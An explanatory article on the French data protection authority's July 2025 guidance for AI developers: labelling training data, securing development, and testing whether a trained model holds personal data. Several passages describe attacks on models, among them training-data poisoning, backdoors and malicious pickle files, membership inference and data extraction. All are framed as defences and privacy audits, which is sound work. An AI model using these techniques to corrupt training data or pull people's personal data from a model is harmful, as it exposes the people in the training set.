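# The CNIL's July 2025 recommendations on data annotation, AI development security and the GDPR status of AI models

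## What did the CNIL publish in July 2025, and is it binding?

On 22 July 2025, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the French data protection authority, announced three new how-to sheets (*fiches pratiques*) on artificial intelligence (CNIL, 2025). They completed a series on developing AI systems under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of information about people. One sheet covers annotation, the labelling of training data. Another covers the security of AI development, and the third gives model providers a method for deciding whether the GDPR applies to a trained model itself. The sheets are not binding, but many passages restate duties that already bind developers under the GDPR.

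A law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL, which is independent of the government but also advises it. It answers questions from companies and the public, handles complaints, carries out inspections and imposes penalties. According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), it had 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million in 2025. It made 323 inspections that year, sent 143 formal notices to comply and imposed 83 sanctions, with fines totalling about €487 million. Its AI unit, set up in 2023, has six people.

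### The GDPR in outline

A town library can illustrate the parts of the GDPR that the sheets rely on. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A borrower's name is personal data, and so is a card number on its own, because the library can look up whose card it is. The library is the controller because it decides why and how to keep loan records. A software firm that hosts the records on the library's instructions is a processor.

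Minimisation means holding only the data the purpose needs, for example a borrower's address for overdue notices but not their religion. Accuracy requires the library to take reasonable steps to correct mistakes, such as a record that still lists a returned book as missing. Security means protecting data against leaks, loss and tampering, with measures ranging from staff passwords to backups. Accountability means the library must be able to demonstrate all this, normally with documents. Before using facial recognition on borrowers at the door, the library would need to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the risks to people and how to reduce them.

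Some of these ideas are harder to apply to AI projects. According to the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a plain-language summary of the whole series, a company that commissions a model from a supplier is the controller if it chooses both the purpose and the means, including the techniques. If it only sets a goal and the supplier designs the system, the supplier is the controller and carries the main duties. Minimisation allows very large training sets, but the developer has to work out beforehand which personal data are useful and collect only those. The criteria that point towards a DPIA include innovative technology, large scale, vulnerable people and sensitive data (such as health, religion and political opinions), and many AI projects will meet more than one.

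The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to those elsewhere that target people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. As the CNIL notes in *Regulations on the protection of personal data*, it can therefore cover a French company's use of a model that someone else trained on another continent, if that model contains personal data. The sheets do not cover police, defence or state security work.

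### Models, systems and what a model retains

The CNIL's *AI how-to sheets on building datasets for the design of AI systems* (2024), a summary of its first consultation on the subject, defines an AI model as the product of training on a dataset, and an AI system as the software into which a developer integrates that model. In a chatbot, the model is the set of numerical parameters that turn a prompt into a reply. The website, the user accounts and the filters that block certain answers belong to the system. In early 2024 the CNIL thought this distinction mattered little for compliance during development, but it matters a good deal in the July 2025 sheet on model status, where the CNIL assesses a model separately from the use of a system built on it.

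The July sheets, like the rest of the series, deal with the development of AI systems, which covers design, building the dataset and training. Deployment begins when the system goes into production. The CNIL separates the two phases because different organisations may run them and because they affect different people. For example, a recruitment tool may be trained on one group's old job applications and later used by an employer to assess other candidates. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, counts as development, and an organisation that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's obligations for the model it produces.

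A model is meant to learn general patterns from its training data, but sometimes it also retains details of particular examples, which is called memorisation. Regurgitation occurs when a generative model reproduces such details in its output. For example, a chatbot trained on customer emails might answer a question with a real customer's telephone number. Regurgitation can happen in ordinary use, without an attack.

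Membership inference is a less direct attack, in which the attacker studies how a model behaves to work out whether a given person's data were in the training set. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the English version of the CNIL's third July sheet, gives the example of a model that recognises household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those homes than about others with the same appliance, and the difference reveals which homes supplied the data.

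Knowing that someone's data was used to train a model can itself reveal something about them, though it may harm nobody if the data came from, say, a study of household energy use. Respondents quoted in the CNIL's *Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025) gave the example of a language model trained on medical letters, from which an attacker might learn a patient's illness.

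### How the CNIL built the guidance

The work goes back to an AI action plan of May 2023, which the CNIL (2024) presents as a response to the growing number of questions about the GDPR that came with generative AI. On 11 October 2023 the CNIL opened a consultation on a first set of draft sheets, which received 43 contributions. It published the final versions in French on 8 April 2024 and in English that June. They covered early steps such as defining a purpose, assigning responsibilities, reusing data and deciding when to carry out a DPIA.

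The CNIL held a second consultation from 10 June to 1 October 2024. It covered seven draft sheets, including those on annotation and security, and a questionnaire on how the GDPR applies to models. The CNIL released the results in stages. On 7 February 2025 the CNIL (2025) issued recommendations on informing people and respecting their rights. Recommendations on legitimate interest followed on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority adopted recommendations on legitimate interest*. Legitimate interest is the legal basis on which a company may use personal data without consent if its aim is lawful, the data are necessary and the effect on people is not disproportionate. The three sheets of 22 July 2025 completed the series, and their English versions are dated 5 January 2026.

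The second consultation drew 62 contributions. The CNIL's *Fiches pratiques IA sur l’annotation des données et la sécurité du développement* (2025) breaks them down as follows:

| Type of contributor | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Private companies | 28 |
| Organisations representing professionals | 11 |
| Law and consulting firms | 4 |
| Academic researchers or research groups | 5 |
| Civil society associations | 3 |
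| Think tank | 1 |
| Individuals | 6 |
| Public administrations | 4 |

The CNIL classes the contributors in the first three rows as for-profit. They sent 43 contributions, just over two thirds of the total, while civil society associations sent three. Complaints about workload therefore take up much of the summary, and the CNIL usually replies that the controller should scale the measures to the risk.

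Contributors in 2024 could comment on drafts of the other two sheets, but for the sheet on model status they had only the questionnaire. The CNIL counted 27 replies, 17 of them from companies. Sixteen of the 27 respondents had mainly legal jobs, five worked on the technical side of AI, and none had a technical role in information security. This is limited input for a text that depends largely on how hard it is to attack a model. By the time it published, the CNIL could also draw on *Avis 28/2024 relatif à certains aspects de la protection des données* (2024), an opinion on AI models by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities.

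With the July sheets the CNIL issued a summary of the whole series and a checklist for product managers, developers, lawyers and security staff.

### What binds and what does not

When contributors to the first consultation asked about the legal value of the sheets, the CNIL explained how to read them. Wording such as "the controller must" signals an existing legal obligation. A recommendation describes a way to meet an obligation. Controllers may choose another way if they can justify it, and they do so on their own responsibility. Good practices go beyond what the law requires.

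All three appear in the CNIL's *Annotating data* (2026). Controllers must tell people that annotation will take place. A developer that fails to do so infringes the GDPR, and the CNIL can respond with a formal notice, an order or a fine. The CNIL also reserves the possibility of requiring a provider to retrain or withdraw a model after a serious incident.

In the same sheet, the CNIL recommends that developers follow a set sequence of steps when they write rules for annotators. A company breaks no rule by using another method to control the quality of its labels, but it needs to be able to explain the choice. If inspectors find that the labels are wrong or excessive, the infringement is the breach of the accuracy or minimisation principle, and the departure from the sheet is at most evidence of how that breach came about. Having an ethics committee follow the annotation work is good practice,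 but a developer runs no legal risk by not having one.

Article 32 of the GDPR makes security an obligation, as the CNIL stresses in *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026), but the level required depends on the risk, the state of the art and the cost. The CNIL therefore told contributors that the measures it lists are not compulsory in general. A small firm may reject any one of them as disproportionate to its project, but the measures it does adopt must still protect the data adequately.

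The checklist makes it hard to tell legal requirements from good practice. The CNIL's *Development of AI Systems*, its English version, puts nearly every item in the imperative. Informing people about annotation, which is compulsory, appears in the same form as running a trial on fictitious data, which the CNIL's own summary treats as good practice. Developers who use the checklist alone may do more than the law requires, or may fail to see which items are compulsory.

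Practitioners tend to give the sheets more weight than their formal status suggests. In *CNIL's latest AI guidance sets practical standards*, Farid Bouguettaya writes that the guidance as a whole translates general principles into "concrete compliance obligations for organisations". "Obligations" is legally too strong a word for anything the CNIL only recommends, but it fairly describes what a company is likely to experience, because the CNIL also carries out the inspections and the company will have to account for each departure from the recommendations.

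French courts have limited what the CNIL can do with such texts. In 2019 the CNIL adopted cookie guidelines that prohibited websites from ever making access conditional on accepting cookies. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, struck out that part on 19 June 2020. Chambers' *Internet use* reports that the court held the CNIL had "exceeded what it can legally do" with such a flexible instrument. The CNIL can therefore use guidance to interpret the GDPR, but not to add a general prohibition of its own.

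The CNIL formally adopted the first sheets as an annexed recommendation in its *Délibération n° 2024-011 du 18 janvier 2024 portant adoption d’une recommandation* (2024). It also ordered publication of the decision in the *Journal officiel*, the official gazette, and said it would add further topics later. It is not clear whether a similar deliberation covers the three sheets of July 2025. The CNIL calls them recommendations in its announcement and mentions no deliberation, but one may still exist. This matters little to developers, since the CNIL described even the formally adopted first sheets as non-binding.

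### Why the sheets do not follow the AI Act's risk classes

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied in stages since 2 February 2025, classifies AI systems by risk as prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, or minimal-risk. Some contributors wanted the CNIL to limit its annotation advice to high-risk systems. Others pointed out that the CNIL's security measures differed from those in the Act.

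The CNIL kept its GDPR advice separate from the AI Act's risk classes because, it said, they measure different risks. Its example is a model trained on sensitive data about vulnerable people that nobody intends to put on the market. A hospital team might build one from psychiatric records for its own research. Such a model may count as minimal-risk under the AI Act or fall outside it, but training the model may still be high-risk processing under the GDPR. The team copies, labels and stores the records, and a leak would harm the patients whether or not anyone sells the model. If the CNIL had tied its advice to the AI Act's classes, the advice would not have covered those patients.

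The argument is right about scope, but it does not mean developers must do everything twice. Both the GDPR and the AI Act apply when personal data go into an AI system, and the CNIL suggests favouring measures that satisfy both, for example in documentation or in defences against attacks on confidentiality. The CNIL also considers a DPIA mandatory when developing a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk involves personal data, but a lower classification does not exempt a system from needing one. The checklist does not cover AI Act duties, so a developer who has completed it still has to check the Act separately.

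The CNIL may end up enforcing both the GDPR and the AI Act. In its May 2026 annual report, it described the roles the French government had assigned it under the AI Act, subject to confirmation by Parliament. They include enforcing the ban on certain AI systems and supervising the market for many high-risk ones, notably in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement.

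## What does the CNIL ask of developers who label data and secure their work?

The CNIL asks developers to attach only accurate and necessary labels to people's data, to tell those people about the labelling, and to choose security measures that match the risk.

Annotation means labelling the data a model learns from. To train a system that detects falls in a nursing home, for example, annotators go through video images and mark each resident as standing or lying down. The model treats those labels as correct and learns to reproduce them on new images. The CNIL's other examples include voice recordings labelled with the speaker's identity, images with the number plates marked, and blood results paired with a doctor's diagnosis. Its advice covers labels that people attach by hand, labels that software generates, and labels that an organisation already holds for another reason, such as a hospital's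 diagnoses.

### When is a label personal data?

One objection in the consultation was that labels often contain no personal data. The CNIL's published reply to contributors, *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), distinguishes two situations in which a label is personal data. The label may itself identify someone, for example by name or customer number, or it may describe data about a person, so that anyone holding both can link them. The label "lying down" identifies nobody on its own, but it becomes information about a nursing-home resident when it is attached to her image. On this reading, almost any label on a recognisable person's data falls under the GDPR.

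### What minimisation and accuracy demand of labels

A label has to be relevant to what the model will do. The CNIL accepts a label as relevant if theory or experiment links it to the model's performance, or if the link is plausible enough. The link can be indirect. For example, developers of a model that recognises traffic signs may also label billboards, so that the model learns not to confuse the two. Labels for the weather or the time of day can help developers find conditions in which a system works less well. The CNIL is more cautious about labels for names, religion or skin colour.

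Minimisation also applies to labels that someone else produced. A developer who buys or downloads a labelled dataset should keep only the relevant labels. A company that sells ready-made datasets should design them so that customers can comply, for example by letting customers choose which categories of label to take.

Developers need objective criteria to keep labels accurate. A label is usually a word or a short phrase, which cannot fully describe anyone, and a system trained on a wrong or degrading label may repeat it when assessing other people. Contributors pointed out that developers cannot always be sure the underlying data are accurate. The CNIL replied that annotators need to correct faulty data only if they notice the fault while labelling. It also conceded that objectivity is a goal rather than a strict constraint when annotators have to use judgement. An unflattering label can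 be accurate and justified, for instance in fighting crime.

### The annotation protocol

The CNIL recommends that developers write an annotation protocol, starting with the choice of labels. Labels should suit the system's purpose, be unambiguous and contain no demeaning terms. When the exact purpose is still unknown, as with a foundation model that others will adapt to many tasks, the labels should match the functions the developer expects. Developers should also look for labels that could stand in for other characteristics. A neighbourhood label, for example, might act as a proxy for ethnic origin and bring discrimination into the system. Labels can also undermine anonymisation, because a shared identifier or timestamp may let someone link several records about the same person.

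The CNIL then asks developers for a documented procedure that assigns tasks, so that only authorised people see the data, and gives annotators a way to report labels that do not work. It also asks developers to log changes and check that the annotation software is secure. The CNIL's *Développement des systèmes d'IA* (2025), the checklist issued with the sheets, adds that developers should train annotators in data protection.

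The procedure should include a validation phase, in which the developer tests the labels and measures how far annotators agree. Agreement serves as a substitute for correctness. *Annotation TAL* (2022), a set of French training slides from ANF TDM, points out that labels often rest on human judgement and that there is no independent answer to compare them with. *Recommandations et méthodologies pour la construction d’un corpus textuel annoté*, a French guide to labelling text, recommends that at least two experts independently label the same sample, perhaps 40 to 50 articles. It also advises a "don't know" label, so that annotators are not forced to categorise unclear cases.

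The CNIL prescribes no measure of agreement. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. As an illustration, suppose two annotators each label 80 of 100 nursing-home images "standing" and 20 "lying", and they agree on 90. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "standing" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the images and "lying" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators achieved:

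κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Kappa is lower than the raw 90% because most images are easy "standing" cases. The same figures imply that the annotators agreed on 75 standing images and only 15 lying ones. Each annotator called 20 images "lying", and the other called five of those "standing", which is a serious level of disagreement for a fall detector. The developer might then define how to label a resident who is halfway out of bed. Even perfect agreement would not prove the labels right, since both annotators could make the same mistake. The CNIL also advises closely examining a random sample to find recurring errors.

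Checks should begin soon after the main labelling work starts and continue throughout. They can include further samples, audits, discussions between annotators and developers, and feedback from users. Labels also need a review before each new use, since images labelled for recognising vehicles may not suit a system that detects pedestrians. Some contributors suggested software that finds prejudice, such as sexism, in text. The CNIL welcomed such tools but warned that fairness measures depend on their designers' choices and work less well for bias against people in several disadvantaged groups at once.

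The CNIL suggests, as good practice, that developers involve an ethics committee from the outset, or a single ethics referent in a small organisation. The committee would help decide whether to label in-house, hire a contractor or avoid labelling by using synthetic (artificially generated) data. It would then help choose the labels and monitor their quality. When contributors objected to the extra organisational work, the CNIL defended the committee as protecting against discriminatory bias, but accepted that it will not always be relevant.

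Contributors also complained about the work of writing a protocol. The CNIL answered that developers already use protocols to get good labels, and that one protocol can serve as a template for later projects. This is convincing for a company that regularly labels data, but less so for a hospital that reuses diagnoses its doctors wrote while treating patients. In such cases the CNIL wants the organisation to make labelling an objective in its own right of the original process, which may well mean new work for staff with no part in the AI project.

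### What people must be told, and their rights over labels

Developers must tell people that their data will be annotated. The CNIL also recommends telling them why, who will do it, how the developer protects the data, and what the contract guarantees annotators on pay, working conditions and psychological support. If a contractor's teams work outside the EU, developers must also tell people that their data will be sent there.

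Several contributors found this excessive. The CNIL replied that the additions are good practice but will not suit every case. It kept the item on annotators' working conditions, arguing that this information can help people judge the risks and decide whether to exercise their rights. That link is rather indirect. The CNIL also allowed developers to prioritise other information if a notice would otherwise become hard to understand. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, did not comment on annotation in its consultation response, *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)*, but argued that the detail of any privacy information should be proportionate to the risk. The CNIL's reply is partly in line with that position.

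In rare cases, the CNIL also considers it good practice to tell people which label they received. One of its examples is a tool that analyses a household's gas consumption. The tool's analysis improves if users can confirm that it correctly identified their boiler or oven.

People's rights over their data also cover the labels. Someone who asks a company for a copy of their data should receive the labels too, and if they have a photograph erased, the company has to erase the label as well. The same applies to the rights to correct data, object to their use and restrict it.

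Portability, the right to take one's data to another service, is narrower. It covers only data that the person provided, and only if the company relies on consent or a contract. For example, users of a voice assistant may consent to share recordings to improve its understanding of speech. If the company's staff then label what each recording contains, portability does not cover the labels, because the staff created them. Users can still see the labels through the right of access.

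The CNIL considers that labelling people rarely counts as profiling, because the aim is generally to classify examples for a model and not to judge individuals. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. Annotation also does not usually trigger the separate GDPR rules on automated decisions, since a training label normally has no legal or similarly significant effect on the person. This reasoning depends on what the label describes. Software that automatically rated job applicants as "reliable" or "unreliable" would come much closer to evaluating someone than an annotator who marks a resident as standing. The outputs of the finished system, however, can often count as automated decisions.

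### Labels that reveal sensitive data

An ordinary photograph can become sensitive data once someone labels it with the subject's ethnic origin. The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, and the organisation must identify one before it starts. French health researchers, for example, may be able to rely on a research exception, but they must also either commit to one of the CNIL's reference methodologies or obtain its authorisation. The CNIL recommends using other data, such as synthetic data, wherever possible.

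If the labelling is lawful, the CNIL recommends extra precautions. Annotators should record objective facts and draw no conclusions beyond what the data contain. For example, they might measure skin colour as a red, green and blue value instead of guessing a person's ethnic origin. That label is still covered by the rules on sensitive data, because the same sheet lists skin colour as an example of such data. The CNIL also advises more frequent or more extensive checks, labelling in-house on local machines, encryption and tighter access controls.

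The developer should also study whether a model trained on the labels could reveal them. Contributors objected that a firm that only labels data cannot do this because it does not know what model its customer will train. The CNIL agreed and now recommends, as good practice, that such firms tell customers about duplicates and unusual records, which can help customers estimate the risk.

### The security duty and how much it requires

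Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. GDPR.eu's *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing* mentions encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), resilient systems and the ability to restore access to data after an incident. The CNIL enforces this duty, and in November 2026 it fined a company €5 million for protecting customer data poorly and keeping it too long, according to its *Conservation des mots de passe clients en clair*. That case concerned stored passwords, not AI, but the same security duty applies to a training set.

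The CNIL sets three objectives for AI development:

- keeping training data and their labels confidential, even if the original data are public;
- protecting the performance and integrity of the system, since mistakes during development can harm people after deployment;
- securing the wider information system, including backups, interfaces and communications.

According to the CNIL, the most likely risks today come from the wider information system, and an attacker may find it easier to exploit a software flaw than to use membership inference. An attacker who gets into a poorly protected backup obtains the training records themselves, while membership inference requires more skill and normally reveals far less. The CNIL gives no incident figures for this judgement, but it is plausible where the model stays behind a company's own defences. The judgement is less convincing for a published model,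 because anyone can study the model without breaking into a system. The CNIL itself warns that open publication makes attacks such as membership inference more likely.

Developers therefore need an ordinary security analysis as well as one specific to AI. The CNIL gives four factors for judging the level of risk:

| Risk factor | What it mainly affects | The CNIL's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the data | Severity of a breach | Leaked bank details do more harm than a leaked postcode |
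| Control over data, models and tools | Likelihood of a breach | A model from a sharing platform may contain corrupted files or a backdoor, a hidden weakness an attacker can use |
| Access to the system and content of its outputs | Likelihood of a breach | Open publication of a language model makes it easier to extract memorised data |
| Intended use | Severity of a failure | A medical diagnostic assistant needs more robustness than a virtual fitting room for dresses |

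Some contributors found the list of measures too demanding for small firms. In reply, the CNIL named the data, the vulnerability of the people concerned and the destination of the model as points to consider, which can help a small firm decide which measures to leave out. A small firm that builds a fitting-room tool can therefore do less than one that builds a diagnostic assistant, but a small firm with health data may still face high costs. The firm also has to choose the measures itself, and the CNIL observed that AI professionals seem to have little training in ordinary risk management and that methods for assessing AI-specific risks are still at the research stage.

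### How the main security measures work

An attacker can poison a training set by inserting or altering examples so that the model learns something false. In the nursing-home case, the attacker might relabel images of fallen residents as "standing". The CNIL recommends that developers verify where data and labels come from and check regularly that nobody has tampered with them.

Vallet (2022), in *AI System Security*, an article from the CNIL's LINC laboratory, describes two defences against poisoning attacks. The first tests how individual training examples affect the model and removes those that reduce its accuracy. The second, called active learning, has a human operator label selected examples during training. Vallet cautions that such defences are not formally guaranteed to stop every attack. For instance, a backdoor triggered only by a rare signal may leave the model's overall accuracy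 unchanged, so the first defence could miss it.

Versioning means keeping a record of each change to a dataset and of the version used to train each model. If poisoned images are found, the developer can check when they entered the dataset and which models were trained on them. Contributors said that logging datasets is technically demanding. The CNIL accepted this and reserved the measure for cases where changes are likely and could have serious consequences.

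Developers often download a trained model and adapt it, but the model file itself can be dangerous. Many developers have stored models in pickle, a Python file format. AI-Radar's *A Key Step for AI Model Security* explains that a pickle file can run arbitrary code when someone opens it, so a malicious model could attack the developer's computer on loading. The CNIL instead recommends safetensors, a format designed to hold only a model's numerical data. This prevents that attack, but a safetensors file can still contain a model with a backdoor in its parameters. The CNIL therefore also recommends using verified models and opening doubtful files in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from other systems.

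To control access, the CNIL recommends that developers give ordinary users and administrators different levels of permission, list privileged users, and keep and analyse logs. It also recommends using fictitious data for security tests that do not need real records, and encrypting backups and communications.

Some contributors wanted the CNIL to recommend homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership also supported the technique. The CNIL declined to recommend it in general because it is impractical in many cases and still a subject of research. In the final sheet, the CNIL presents it only as an option to explore, and notes that it requires extra computation and suits a limited range of models.

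Where sensitive data make up a significant part of a training set, the CNIL recommends storing them separately, with their own encryption and project-specific accounts, so that an intruder who gets into the main system still cannot read them. One contributor pointed out that this could make the sensitive data easier to find, especially if they had previously been mixed with harmless data. The CNIL agreed that developers should weigh this risk against the protection gained, and added a warning to the sheet. The benefit depends largely on whether the separate store has stronger protection, because a labelled folder under the same password would only help an intruder.

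The CNIL accepted other suggestions from contributors. It added an inventory of software components, so that a developer can quickly tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects its system. It also added plans for responding to incidents and for returning to an earlier version.

Some measures concern a system's later use, and contributors asked why developers should be responsible for them. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership pointed to a draft recommendation to provide a way of stopping the system, noting that developers often do not know how customers will use a model. The CNIL replied that usually only the supplier can build such a function, while the user decides when to use it. The final sheet does not list the function among its measures, but it does ask developers to explain a system's limits to users, help them interpret results, and control outputs, for example with filters.

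Finally, the CNIL recommends security audits, by the developer's own staff or by outsiders, in which testers try the most common attacks. An audit should cover the backups and interfaces as well as the model, because the CNIL considers them among the most likely sources of risk.

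## When does a trained model itself fall under the GDPR?

A trained model falls under the GDPR if someone could obtain personal data about the people in its training set by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR uses this standard to decide whether a person is identifiable, taking into account cost, time, available technology and access to other information. If the likelihood of this is insignificant, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it, although it still applies to the training. The CNIL took this test from the EDPB and turned it into a procedure that providers can follow and document.

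### The EDPB's test

On 4 September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. National authorities had no common position at the time. The EDPB replied on 17 December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which also covers legitimate interest and models trained unlawfully.

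Models designed to give out data about people in their training set can never be anonymous. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and a model designed to answer questions about a particular person using personal data it was trained on.

Other models may retain personal data without anyone intending it. The EDPB describes such information as "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form that may differ from the original records. Paragraph 43 of the Opinion sets two conditions for calling one of these models anonymous:

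- the likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Direct extraction is mainly a risk from people who have a copy of the model, whereas any chatbot user can send queries. Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", so a model that protects all but one of a million patients fails the test. The EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data that comes from statistical inference.

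The EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The next sentence of the Opinion calls for a case-by-case assessment, so the phrase does not mean that no such model is ever anonymous. The EDPB did not estimate how many models would fail that assessment. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), which announces a testing project, goes further and attributes to the Opinion the view that the GDPR applies to these models "in many cases". The EDPB itself wrote that authorities should, by default, expect a model to need a thorough evaluation. In practice, this still leaves the provider to prove anonymity.

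### Who does the analysis

Every time a developer trains a model on personal data, the CNIL wants an analysis of whether the model itself falls under the GDPR. The provider, who is normally the controller for the training, is usually responsible for this analysis.

Many respondents to the CNIL's 2024 questionnaire thought that customers could not assess a model alone. A customer would need the training code, detailed technical documentation and all or a sample of the training data. Intellectual property law or the GDPR may prevent the provider from sharing these. Open-source models are even harder to assess because their developers rarely publish the training data. Respondents thought customers who fine-tune a model on their own data could do more, since they at least know what data they added.

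### Signs of memorisation

The provider begins with a list of indicators that a model may have memorised personal data. Most of them concern the training data or the way the developer trained the model:

| Indicator | Why it matters | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying or precise data, such as names, faces or exact dates of birth | Anyone who obtains the data can tell whom they concern | Delete or generalise the details, or replace names with codes |
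| Rare or unusual records | Models tend to memorise them first | Remove them or merge them into broader groups |
| Exact or approximate duplicates | Repetition makes memorisation more likely | Remove the duplicates |
| Many parameters relative to the amount of training data | The model can capture individual details as well as general patterns | Use a smaller model |
| Overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the training data | The model may have learned particular examples | Use training methods that favour general patterns |
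| No formal privacy guarantee in training | One record can strongly affect the model | Use differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of each record |
| Fine-tuning on personal data | Memorisation can occur at this stage too | Anonymise the data or use differential privacy |

The CNIL also looks at what the model does. It is more suspicious of generative models, because they produce content similar to their training data, and of types of model that researchers have already attacked successfully in a comparable setting.

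A single indicator can be enough to require testing. The CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' location, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, so an attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether those patients have cancer. Respondents to the questionnaire ranked rare records last among the six criteria the CNIL proposed, partly because most datasets contain some. The CNIL's example suggests that they underrated this criterion, because the people most exposed are often those with few others like them in the data.

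In its questionnaire, the CNIL had suggested that the risk might be low enough to skip the analysis if none of the six criteria applied. But in the final sheet, it says that the absence of indicators gives no certainty and never rules out the need for attack tests. For instance, a few well-chosen prompts may prove that a chatbot has memorised something, but if they produce nothing, other prompts might still extract memorised data.

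Several respondents had warned that a list without thresholds would require an in-depth analysis of every model trained on personal data. The final sheet comes close to requiring this, since the CNIL expects attack tests in most cases. Its stricter position follows from the EDPB's test, which is meant to protect each person. Most indicators describe a dataset or model as a whole, but a model can memorise a record that appears only once.

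### Attack tests and the hospital example

Before testing, the provider works out which attack methods are reasonably likely to be used, including extraction techniques still in development. It must also consider attacks by people who should not have access to the model, such as a thief who copies it. A published model generally needs tougher tests than one used only by a few employees. A contract forbidding misuse does not replace technical protection.

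The tests can include attempts to make the model regurgitate training data, to infer whether particular data was in the training set and to reconstruct training records. The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving to harder ones. If an attack succeeds, the provider identifies the type of data obtained and then decides whether to continue.

In the CNIL's main example, a hospital builds a language model to help doctors write consultation reports. The hospital trains the model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which codes replace the patients' names. The indicators suggest that the model needs testing. In the tests, simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text, but none from the medical reports.

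The hospital can stop testing there, but it must then assume that simple attacks could also extract the medical reports, and protect the model accordingly. Or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. Further testing cannot make the model anonymous, because the simple queries have already shown that it contains extractable personal data, but it can help the hospital choose safeguards more accurately. If the harder attacks fail to extract the reports, the hospital may be able to justify lighter protection than it would need if patients' diagnoses were easy to extract. A hospital that plans to apply strict protection anyway has little reason to run more tests.

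### What the provider must be able to show

A provider that considers its model anonymous must be able to show the analysis to the CNIL. The file should contain:

- any DPIA, or the reasons for not carrying one out, and any advice from the data protection officer, the organisation's adviser on the GDPR;
- the measures taken to reduce identification, for each source of training data and at each stage of the model's life;
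- any theoretical analysis of the model's resistance, for example based on the ratio of training data to parameters;
- in most cases, the results of attack tests.

The EDPB adds that test reports should state who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If an authority cannot confirm from the provider's records that the measures were effective, it may find that the provider has breached the accountability principle, even if the model is anonymous. The CNIL also considers it good practice to share the analysis with customers.

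### Why "insignificant" is hard to measure

Suppose a provider tests a model with membership inference. The attack flags 60% of members, the people whose data were in the training set, and 5% of non-members. An attacker tries it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members. The attack flags 60 members and 495 of the 9,900 non-members, 555 people in all. The share of flagged people who really are members is:

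60 / 555 ≈ 11%

The attacker would be wrong about almost nine in ten of the people flagged. But a flag raises the chance that someone is a member from 1% to 11%, which could matter a great deal if the training set came from an HIV clinic. The share of correct flags also depends on whom the attacker targets. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were members, the same attack would flag 3,000 members and 250 non-members, and 92% of the flags would be correct.

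Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL gives a number below which a likelihood is insignificant. The EDPB took the word "insignificant" from judgments of the EU Court of Justice. When the CNIL asked in its questionnaire whether a threshold was possible, five respondents said no and four said yes. Opponents argued that the tests were not robust enough and that any threshold would depend on the model and its data. Supporters suggested a maximum success rate for attacks, or a limit based on differential privacy.

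A single success rate would be a poor threshold, because the same attack can be right 11% or 92% of the time. Providers would do better to report how often an attack flags records that were in the training data and how often it flags records that were not, with separate figures for the most exposed records. Authorities would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Until they do, two providers with identical results could reach opposite conclusions about whether their models fall under the GDPR.

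### What experiments have found

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information small language models can store. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, so any ability to predict the sequences had to come from memorisation. They enlarged the datasets until the amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

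If that rate held for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model could store about 29 billion bits. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so a million of them would fill only about 0.1% of that capacity. The model need not spread its storage evenly over its training text. If it did, 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would get roughly 0.002 bits each, far too little to reproduce anyone's data.

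Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 in experiments modelled on those of Morris and colleagues. The CNIL suggests measuring memory capacity as one of its tests, but the result evidently depends on the set-up and cannot show whose data a model has stored.

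Morris and colleagues also tried a simple form of membership inference on models trained on ordinary text. It became less accurate as the training set grew relative to the model, so they predict that it does no better than guessing on models trained with at least 100 tokens per parameter, which in their view includes all contemporary language models. This is reassuring for the average record, but the EDPB's test concerns any data subject. The researchers had also carefully removed duplicates from the training text, which a developer using raw web data may not do.

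A stronger attack gave somewhat better results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters on web text. In their main experiments, they compared each target model with 128 similar models. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random example not used in training, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

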